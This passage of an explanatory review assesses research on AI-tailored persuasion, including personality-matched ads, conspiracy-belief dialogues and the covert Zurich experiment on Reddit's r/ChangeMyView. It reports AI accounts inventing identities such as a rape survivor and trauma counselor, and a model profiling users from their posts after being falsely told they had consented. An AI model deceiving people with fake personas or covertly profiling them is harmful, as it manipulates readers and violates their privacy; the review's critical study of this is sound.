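This is the best evidence so far that personality data can improve on a generic message. The personality scores were six to nine months old, so the ads worked without a new questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a pair of shoes.

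However, the two kinds of ad differed in more than personality. The generic Rome ad printed in the paper has about 70 words, while the three personalized examples have between 94 and 122. The longer ads had room for more attractions, and asking for an ad aimed at a particular sort of person may produce a livelier ad, whoever reads it. The fourth study could have tested this by showing some people an ad written for someone else's personality, but it did not include such a group.

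More personality data didn't obviously help either. The researchers had planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but it addressed each trait in a separate sentence, so they switched to a single trait to keep the ads coherent. That was a limitation of a 2023 model, and a current one might combine the traits better.

Across all four studies, the researchers count 33 tests of matching, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. That is far more than chance would produce, and it is good evidence that people like ads written for their own traits. The results show little about how much personality data adds to an already good message, because most of the tests had no generic message for comparison.

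### Political ads matched to openness

Simchon and colleagues tested matching political ads to a single personality trait, openness. They first used a language model to score how well each of ten real ads that British Facebook users had seen would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and gave lower ratings to ads whose scores were further from their own openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high and low in openness. Each model's ads went to about 800 people, who saw either the high-openness or the low-openness version of ten ads.

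Matching mattered much less for the AI's ads. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.07 to 0.08 for the real ads, 0.03 for ChatGPT's and 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 effect wasn't quite significant (*P* = 0.057). Some of the larger effect for the real ads may reflect interest in the subject, because those ads covered different subjects while the AI's two versions made the same political point. The study had no generic version for comparison.

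Simchon and colleagues call the effects "rather small" but argue that they could matter in a close election. They simulated 100,000 people and estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would "persuade" another 2,490. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of an ad moved above 3 out of 5, whether or not they changed their vote or their opinion of a party or policy. The researchers defend ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, but as the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev showed, the better-liked message isn't necessarily more persuasive, even with such a correlation.

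### When the topic matters more than the reader

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared AI ads with human ones in two experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5 or human writers wrote one-line ads for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants each rated one ad. People high in openness rated the phone in GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. They were also more inclined to buy it. The neuroticism ads didn't appeal more to neurotic people, who if anything gave lower ratings.

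But this comparison is between different readers of the same ad. People high in openness like new things, so they may be keener on an unfamiliar phone whatever the ad says. Participants also picked their favorite of the four ads, and 58% chose one of the two openness ads, which suggests that appealing to openness is a good way to sell phones to people in general.

In the second experiment, which had 800 new participants, AI ads based on a general principle (authority, consensus, reasoning or scarcity) won 59% of choices against human ads based on the same principle. In the personality experiment, AI and human ads were nearly level, at 51% to 49%. These results can't show that general principles work better than personality, because the second experiment also used much newer models, including GPT-5, added AI-generated images, and had one of the researchers pick the best ad from three models'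 attempts. Meguellati and colleagues say that the different measurements also rule out a direct comparison of effect sizes.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) examined the role of the product in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. In three studies with 618 people in China, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it, and participants compared them on an 11-point scale. The first study matched messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination to openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked only for vaccination messages based on conscientiousness.

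The smartwatch ads suggest why. GPT-4's ad for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and hardly mentioned what it did. The ad for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, and participants as a whole preferred it. As suggested earlier, tailoring may have made GPT-4's messages about NATO worse in the same way, by leaving less room for the best general argument.

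In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 which features both versions had to mention, so that only the style varied. Matching then had a small to moderate effect in nearly every case. The fixed content may explain the improvement, but the evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different participants and the first was small enough to miss some effects of this size.

The third study added five topics, also with fixed content. Matching had a significant effect in 16 of 18 tests, but the tests were not independent because they used three similar questions about each of six pairs of messages. In 13 of the 18, one version was also more popular with participants overall. Most people preferred an extraverted style for a music festival and a warm, agreeable style for disaster relief, whatever their own personality. Bottled water was not stereotypically associated with either style,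 and neither was more popular overall.

Xu and colleagues found that personality and the topic both mattered. Targeting can't help if the stereotype is strong enough to make one version best for everyone. The average preference for the extraverted festival ad was at least 0.65 standard deviations. The largest gap between people high and low in any trait was 0.68, which would put the two halves about 0.34 above and below the average. Even the less extraverted half must therefore have preferred the extraverted ad on average, so an organizer who knew only which half each person belonged to should still have sent that ad to everyone. For bottled water, the two halves could prefer different styles, so a personality score might help.

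### Better profiles or easier tests?

These experiments don't show that psychological profiles are more useful than demographic ones. Their results look better mainly because they asked an easier question.

| Experiment | Profile | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty and crossword ads | Extraversion or openness, guessed from Likes | Mismatched ad | Purchases or installs |
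| Matz and colleagues, puzzle game | Audience's average extraversion | Company's usual ad | Installs |
| *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, first three studies | Big Five, values or ideology | Messages for other traits or values | Ratings and stated willingness to pay |
| The same, fourth study | Most pronounced Big Five trait | Generic ad | Ratings and stated willingness to pay |
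| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Mismatched ad | Ratings |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first experiment | Openness or neuroticism | Same ad, other readers | Ratings and stated intentions |
| Xu and colleagues | Big Five | Ad for the opposite trait | Relative ratings |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic and mismatched messages | Attitudes |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Attitudes |

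None of the personality experiments in the table measured participants' attitudes both before and after the message. The small debate study by Timm and colleagues did, but its profiles, which included Big Five scores, brought no detectable benefit.

Demographic targeting can also look successful if targeted messages are compared only with mismatched ones. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to the reader's correct profile did much better than those tailored to a mismatched one, but a generic message beat both.

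The climate speeches allow a rough comparison of ideology and moral values within one study. Participants' position on a scale from conservative to liberal predicted how they divided their points between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning speeches. The coefficient was 0.22, about as strong as those for fairness, authority and loyalty, and stronger than those for care and purity. A campaign that knew people's ideology would have gained little from also using the morality questionnaire. Ideology was among the facts GPT-4 already had in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts.

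The topic may also affect how well personality targeting works. An ad for Rome can truthfully offer nightlife to one visitor and ruins to another. Two people deciding whether to support NATO are considering the same alliance, so the best argument may depend less on how outgoing they are.

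## Profiles inferred from posting history: the Reddit experiment

In most of the experiments so far, people filled in a form and researchers gave their answers to the AI. A persuader outside a study rarely has such a form, and may have to guess what someone is like from what they have written online. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. Language models replied to posts, sometimes using a profile that another model had inferred from the poster's earlier comments. Personalized replies earned a "delta", the forum's award for changing someone's view, 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for generic replies. The experiment was far too small to distinguish that difference from zero.

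The experiment became notorious because the researchers didn't tell people they were part of it and because some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counselor. After an outcry in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish, so the main source for their results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract.

### From post to reply

People who post on r/ChangeMyView must start answering replies within three hours, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of their opinion. A poster can award a delta without switching sides. In one exchange reproduced in the abstract, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a commenter who warned of resentment between physics and English teachers. The poster thanked the commenter for raising factors they had ignored, but did not say they had given up the proposal.

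The researchers' system handled each new post in six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, because some of the models had no later training data.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to a generic, personalized or "community-aligned" reply, and balanced the groups by topic and readability.
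3. For personalized replies only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models wrote 16 drafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B shared the work for generic and personalized replies. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the community-aligned ones.
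5. Another model judged the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The models read each post, so even the generic replies drew on the poster's own reasons. The profile added only five background facts, so this was a demanding test of personalization, as were the debates by Timm and colleagues.

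The tournament may also have worked against personalization. The abstract doesn't specify whether the judge saw the profile. A judge without it would have picked the draft that seemed most persuasive in general, and could have rejected the one best suited to the poster.

### What the profile added

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
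| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human (all direct replies) | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The analysis covers 478 posts. If the three AI groups were equal in size, each had about 159, which works out at about 29 deltas for personalized replies and 27 for generic ones. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.180 \times 0.820}{159} + \frac{0.168 \times 0.832}{159}} \approx 0.043$$

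Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 1.2-point gain runs from roughly −7 to +9.5 points. The profile could therefore have cut the success rate by about two fifths or raised it by more than half.

As an odds ratio, the gain is about 1.09, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.9. That interval easily includes both no effect and the 49% higher odds that GPT-4 seemed to get from six facts in the live debates.

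The experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the profile raised the delta rate from 17% to about 30% or more. Detecting a true gain of 1.2 percentage points would take nearly 16,000 posts per group. The two groups together yielded about 320 usable posts in four months, so collecting enough for both would have taken about 33 years at that pace.

The result is evidence against the more dramatic fears. If guessing someone's age, politics and other traits doubled an AI's success rate, personalized replies should have earned deltas about 34% of the time, and an experiment of this size would very probably have shown it. Beyond that, it provides almost no evidence about how useful such a profile is.

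The community-aligned replies did 7.8 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that is barely statistically significant if the groups were the same size. Training a model to imitate successful comments may have made the replies less persuasive, but a single model wrote all 16 drafts instead of three models sharing the work, and that could also explain the gap.

Press reports focused on the comparison with humans. For example, Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times more successful than people. The AI's generic replies alone did about six times as well as human ones, so the profile can't be the main reason for the AI's lead.

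### Deleted posts and easy rivals

The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped 583 of them (55%) because someone later deleted the post. This is a serious problem because the deletions came after random assignment and could depend on the reply. Suppose the AI sent 350 personalized and 350 generic replies, and each kind earned 30 deltas. If 190 unconvinced posters in the personalized group and 170 in the generic group deleted their posts, the rates among the remaining posts would be 30/160 (18.8%) and 30/180 (16.7%). Personalized replies would appear about 2 percentage points more persuasive only because more of the unconvinced posters who received them deleted their posts.

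Leaving out the missing posts could also inflate the AI's lead over humans. The 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. If the other 583 produced none, the overall AI success rate falls from 14.6% to 6.6%. A cruder estimate, based on totals in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, is 7.7% (137 deltas from 1,783 comments). Both figures are still more than twice the human rate, but well below six times that rate.

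The humans were also easy to beat. Their 2.7% is an average over every direct reply, presumably including hasty ones and ones that arrived after the poster had stopped reading. The AI posted the best of 16 drafts, usually early, and only where its training data was recent enough. (The researchers report that their results held up when they accounted for how quickly each comment appeared.)

A better comparison in the paper's abstract is with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized replies would have ranked in the 99th percentile of these users and the generic ones in the 98th. Among experts, who also had at least 30 earlier deltas, they would have ranked in the 98th and 96th percentiles respectively. That is impressive for models from 2024, although the deleted posts affect this comparison too.

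People on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most targets of persuasion. Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot was much less persuasive when it slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations than when it argued openly.

### How well models guess personal details

A wrong profile can make a message worse, so the value of an inferred profile depends on its accuracy. The abstract reports no accuracy figures. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling model's instructions, which list clues to look for, such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of a first job. The model chose an age bracket, gender, ethnicity and political orientation from short lists and named a city or country, but it could answer "unknown" to any of these. A "personalized" reply to someone with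 a short posting history may therefore have used little personal information.

Other research suggests that models are good at guessing personal attributes from people's posts. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested nine language models on Reddit comments. GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time across all attributes, and 86% of the time for location, where it had no list of options to choose from. The large version of Llama 2 was correct 66% of the time and the small version 51%. All the models did worse on the examples that human labelers had found hard.

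If the Zurich profiler was right 85.5% of the time on each attribute, and its errors were independent, it got all five right for about 46% of posters (0.855⁵). But a reply may use only one of the five. Suppose a reply gains 3 points when that attribute is correct and loses 3 when it is wrong. At 85.5% accuracy, the average gain would be about 2.1 points, so the errors would reduce the benefit by about 30%.

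Models can also infer far more than five facts about a person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a GPT-4 system that found an average of 86 attributes for each of a selected group of Reddit users. Accuracy rose with the system's stated confidence, from 85% at the lowest level to 100% at the top two, so a persuader could avoid most mistakes by using only the confident guesses. However, accuracy was measured against human judgment, so misleading comments could have led the judges and the system to make the same mistake.

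Inferring traits from someone's posts doesn't require a language model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) converted Reddit comments into numbers and trained simple classifiers on them, which often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender, country and personality type. Their performance varied with the trait and the subreddit (a forum within Reddit). For example, someone's comments about housing costs may reveal their country but not their personality.

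Inference is harder when a chatbot has to draw the details out of someone. *Beyond Memorization* includes a simulation in which GPT-4 played both a prying chatbot and the 20 users it talked to. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. For sex the figure was 67.9%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

All of this evidence concerns whether a model can infer a person's attributes. A model could get every attribute right and still be no more persuasive. This seems to have happened when Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 facts that people had reported about themselves.

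### Invented identities

Many of the AI comments also contained false claims about who wrote them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described the crime in detail. Another, writing "as a Black man", said that Black people were a good topic for a "victim game". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

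Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the archive with the help of a language model. Of 1,532 comments, 42.9% claimed a social, professional or personal identity for the writer, and 64.7% appealed to experience. Earlier research on the forum had found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority.

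Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46.1% of comments referred to identities such as race, age or religion, but this figure doesn't measure personalization. Their examples include a comment about teenagers in general and another about American tourists.

A reader who gives weight to a survivor's testimony when no survivor exists has been manipulated. Part of the AI's advantage over humans may therefore have come from lying to readers when most people were honest with them. The invented identities could also have affected the comparison between personalized and generic replies. If the profiler inferred that a poster was a veteran and the AI then claimed to be one too, the profile would have helped it choose its lie, as profiles did when Timm and colleagues let a model invent statistics to suit its opponent. Nobody can check this from the archive, because it doesn't show which comments were personalized.

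### How the experiment came out

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologized for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. More than a month of argument followed, according to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database. On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users what had happened.

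By then the moderators had complained to the University of Zurich. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) includes parts of the university's reply. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said that it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks "minimal".

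Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the accounts involved. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The researchers also issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

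The extended abstract describes the study as approved by the university's ethics committee. But according to the university, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers didn't fully comply with the rules.

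The university also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. It also meant that Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university opened an internal inquiry, but it is unclear how that ended or what became of Reddit's legal demands.

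The university's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Reddit promised better detection of fake accounts, though it had already caught many of those used in this experiment. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that 21 of the 34 accounts had been under a shadow ban, which hides an account's comments from other users without telling its owner. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators' complaint before it banned the accounts outright. The shadow bans also raise the question of how many of the "failed" replies no other user saw.

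As of November 2026, Reddit still asked accounts to prove they were run by a person only when it already suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The researchers had written that no forum user ever voiced suspicion that AI was behind the experiment's comments.

### Arguments about consent

The researchers argued that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, so the AI was giving them what they wanted. They also said that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that none of the comments argued for harmful positions. This defense has some merit. Paid participants know that someone is studying them, but the targets of a covert campaign would not be told about it, so experiments with paid participants may give a poor picture of what such a campaign could achieve.

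Research ethics allows deception in some cases. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before waiving consent she would check that the study carries only the risks of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge would be worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In an organized community, they also need permission from whoever looks after it, just as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

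By these standards the experiment failed on several counts. The researchers didn't ask the moderators. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out the low-risk category by itself, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it, but the researchers had less excuse because they reviewed every comment. They also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and instructed it not to worry about privacy.

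Others stressed the harm to the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in a post quoted by Retraction Watch whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Losing that trust would harm everyone who uses the forum, including people who never received an AI reply, and individual consent forms wouldn't have prevented it. Members would have had to agree to the experiment as a group, or the moderators would have had to agree on their behalf.

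The two sides also disagreed about publication. In a passage in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*, the moderators argued that publishing would encourage further intrusions and that researchers should be deterred from treating communities this way. The university had first replied that the value of the findings outweighed such concerns. The outcome arguably served neither side, because the abstract circulated anyway and newspapers repeated its most striking numbers, while the details that could be used to check them, such as how many posts disappeared from each group, stayed private.

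The claim that there was no other way to do the research is weakest for the question of personalization. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions to measure how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers sent bots into conspiracy forums and identified them as research bots on their profiles, though not in each comment, so some users may have missed the disclosure.

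Secrecy matters for comparing an AI with a human, because people may respond differently once they know which is which. That reason doesn't apply to comparing personalized with generic replies, because an AI wrote both. Researchers could recruit Reddit users who agree to share their posting history and to receive AI arguments on a view they hold, then randomly choose whose history the AI uses. They could also ask each person whether the inferred profile was correct, which no one could ask the people in the Zurich experiment.

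## A person's own stated reasons: dialogues about conspiracy beliefs

The AI in the Zurich experiment used guesses about each Reddit user's age, politics and location. A persuader can also use the reasons people give for a belief, which are more relevant to changing it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory wrote down their evidence for it, and an AI argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

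The researchers expected the AI to succeed partly because it could tailor its rebuttal to each believer. Their experiment didn't test this, because the control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Later studies indicate that the AI needs facts to persuade people, but leave it much less clear whether it needs to know their reasons for believing.

### How the dialogues worked

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) published the experiment in *Science* as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It had seven steps:

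1. The participant named a conspiracy theory they found credible, then described the evidence or events that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, condensed the theory into one sentence.
3. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50.
4. Software randomly assigned about 60% of the remaining participants to a conversation about their theory. The others talked to the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
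5. In the first group, the software gave GPT-4 Turbo the theory, the rating and the person's reasons, and told it to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The model received the reasons as the opening message of the chat, so its first reply was already a rebuttal.
6. The two exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI's messages often ran to hundreds of words.
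7. The participant rated the same sentence again.

The 20% is a share of the starting belief, so a person who began at 80 and moved by that proportion would end at 64. The researchers followed up with participants in the first of their two studies after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound.

One participant believed that someone had killed Princess Diana so that Prince Charles could remarry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), the AI pointed out that Charles did not remarry until eight years after the crash. This addressed the motive the participant had given, but it would do little to persuade a believer who was suspicious of, say, the driver or the route.

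### The correction

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that some of the published numbers were hard to reproduce for two reasons. The analysis code had not applied the rules for excluding participants as the article described, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset.

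The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves. They said their corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and size. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

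On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It contains data from 2,094 people who passed the screening, 748 in the first study and 1,346 in the second, compared with 2,190 in the original article. In the corrected data, 2,044 people rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

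*Science* appears not to have published the correction as of early December 2026. The original article reported effects of 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second, relative to the control group. Both figures come from the uncorrected data, so the exact values may change. But the error would have to be far larger to erase an effect of that size, and other researchers have also found the effect.

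### What a chat about cats can't show

Costello and colleagues theorized that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had failed because they didn't address the particular evidence that convinced each believer. Committed believers often know a great deal about their subject, and two people can believe the same theory on different evidence. An AI can answer whatever evidence a person brings up, which a standard rebuttal may miss.

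A later experiment supports the premise. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues examined the reasons of 112 people who wrote about the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are conspiring to replace white Christians with other groups. Claims that only one participant made accounted for 60% of the claims supporting this theory and 31% to 53% of those supporting the other five, so no leaflet of reasonable length could answer every claim.

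But people with different reasons may still respond to the same argument. One person may suspect the moon landing was faked because the flag waves, and another because the stars are missing, but both might find it hard to explain why the Soviet Union never objected. If that argument works best on both of them, a persuader gains nothing by asking for their reasons.

The 20% is the combined effect of many differences between the conversation about a participant's theory and the control conversation. People in the first group read a lot of facts about their theory, learned that a knowledgeable source rejected it, and could raise objections. The AI also responded to the reasons they gave for believing it.

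Answering a person's reasons could even be a handicap. Before news coverage of the study began, the researchers set up a website, DebunkBot, where anyone could have such a conversation. Its instructions told the model to persuade visitors "based on their reasoning". Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, reports that 61% of the visitors in the data were less certain of their theory afterwards and 17% were more certain. (There was no control group, and the visitors were unusually educated and mostly Democrats.)

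Dollman also tried the bot, arguing that the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory. The bot made its most convincing point only after he asked, three quarters of the way through, for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. He suspects that the AI is too reactive and lets the believer choose what to argue about. This is one person's experience, but it fits a pattern in the earlier experiments, where tailoring seemed to leave less room for the best general argument.

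### Eight versions of the dialogue

*Just the Facts* (2026) examined which elements the effect depends on. Its first study had 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation, most of which changed one thing about the original.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Almost nothing; this was a close copy of the original dialogue |
| No facts | The AI called the theory false but used no evidence, counterarguments or reasoning |
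| Just the facts | The AI gave relevant facts and counterarguments but aimed to inform, not persuade |
| Concise | The AI wrote much shorter replies |
| Declared aim | Participants learned that the AI wanted to change their minds |
| Debate | Participants were asked to debate the AI |
| Order | The questions about conspiracy belief came in a different order |
| Summary | The AI's summary of the belief was more or less specific |

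*Just the Facts* found no effect in the version where the AI had to persuade people without any counterevidence. All the other versions reduced belief, including the one in which the AI wasn't trying to persuade anybody. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence and reasoning.

The study concludes that the dialogues work mainly through "factual, targeted counterarguments". It tested the role of facts by removing them, but the AI had the person's reasons in all eight versions, so the study did not test the effect of targeting.

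In the version without facts, the AI still had the person's belief and their reasons for it, but this information was useless when the AI wasn't allowed to answer with evidence. The AI could have tried flattery or fear, as a human persuader might have, because its instructions ruled out only rational argument.

The results for the successful versions call for some caution. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, enough to detect differences of 5 or 6 points between versions but not much smaller ones. Shorter replies could have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 3 points without a detectable difference in the results.

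A separate experiment ruled out another explanation, that people change their minds because they see AI as unusually neutral or knowledgeable. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* told some of its 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well whether or not participants were told this, which again suggests that the content of the messages persuaded them. This result doesn't show whether that content has to fit the individual.

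### Flat statements and lists of facts

Three other projects compared the dialogue with something more relevant than a chat about pets. Rabb and colleagues had 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic theory talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about it, talk to Claude about working from home, or read a short statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counterarguments.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who thought fraud had tainted the 2020 US presidential election. The comparison AI told them to stop believing this but wasn't allowed to argue rationally. The prompts Hopkins, Costello and colleagues printed in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* show that even this AI received the person's reasons.

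The third project, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), studied conspiracy theories about events that had just happened. It recruited 472 believers within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to an AI about their theory, some talked to it about another topic, and others all read the same list of the facts known so far.

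The table shows how many more points belief fell after the dialogue than after each alternative, on a 0 to 100 scale. Participants rated a theory they had described in their own words.

| Belief | Dialogue compared with unrelated chat | With a flat statement | With a list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 9.3 | – |
| 2020 election fraud, first experiment | – | 2.4 | – |
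| 2020 election fraud, second experiment | 3.1 | 3.2 | – |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | 7.0 | – | 5.6 |
| Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 | – | 6.5 |

(For election fraud, the table uses the preregistered sample. Another analysis of the same experiments found larger falls, of a little over 4 points.)

The last column comes closest to comparing tailored with generic rebuttal. Subtracting it from the first column shows that the list of facts reduced belief by only about 1 point more than an unrelated chat did. The dialogue was five to seven times as effective as the list.

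Tailoring is only one possible explanation for this large gap. The list set out what was known and left readers to draw their own conclusions, while the AI argued that the conspiracy theory was wrong. The AI could also do more than present facts. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often told people to be patient, asked them what would change their minds, or sent them to reliable sources. Much of this advice would suit almost any believer, whatever their reasons.

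The dialogue's lead over the list also depended on the question. The lead shrank to 3.2 points and wasn't quite significant when everyone was asked an identically worded question about whether there was a cover-up behind the assassination attempt on Trump. On the cover-up question after Kirk's death, it was 5.9 points, close to the lead on people's own theories. The dialogue didn't reliably beat the list on trust in the official explanation in either experiment. A rebuttal of someone's personal theory should have the most effect on answers about that theory, and a persuader who wants to change the wider belief may gain less from it.

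The flat statement about election fraud had a similarly odd result. In the second experiment, it did not change people's confidence in their own claims, but their belief that fraud had changed the outcome fell by 3.3 points, slightly more than after the factual dialogue (2.8). The other analysis of the same data reversed that order, so the difference supports no firm conclusion.

### Answering everybody's reasons at once

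Untailored facts can also change minds if there are enough of them. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) describes a course on election security that conservative Republicans took in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. Its roughly 24 illustrated modules covered subjects such as the chain of custody and voting by non-citizens. The study had 871 participants, including a control group that took a similar course on the three branches of government. The researchers paid people for learning the material and made clear that they would earn nothing extra for changing their opinions.

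Confidence in the 2020 election rose by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to the control group. Among people who started below the midpoint, it rose by 15.2 points. The effects persisted two weeks later, after the election.

Those figures are several times larger than the ones for the election-fraud dialogues, in which the AI was given each person's reasons. The course shows that an intervention can substantially change an entrenched political belief without first asking people why they hold it. But the comparison doesn't show that generic facts work better than tailored ones, because the course was much longer, and the two projects recruited different people and asked different questions. The course also wasn't entirely impersonal, since it came with an AI tutor that could explain the modules.

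The course may have worked by covering so many claims that most participants found their own among them. If so, a persuader can either ask for someone's reasons and answer one of them, or answer twenty without asking. AI has made long answers easy to write, but people still have to be willing to read them, and Stagnaro and colleagues had to pay their participants to do so.

A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of tailoring. Researchers would recruit people who believe the same conspiracy theory, ask all of them for their reasons, and have an AI write each person one rebuttal of fixed length. Some would read a rebuttal of their own reasons, some a rebuttal of another believer's reasons, and some the AI's best general case against the theory. Participants would not be able to reply, because if they could, they would tell even a "generic" AI their reasons. If belief ratings have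 a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting beliefs, the experiment would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage from tailoring.

The most direct evidence so far comes from the British study of political conversations, where a package that included putting people's own reasons in the prompt added less than half a point. Tailoring may work better on conspiracy theories, because believers' reasons are often checkable factual claims. Reasons for a political view may involve no factual mistake, as when a man opposes a fuel tax because he has no bus.

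### The same dialogue in reverse

Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine 128 of the AI's claims from the original conversations. The checker rated 127 true and one misleading.

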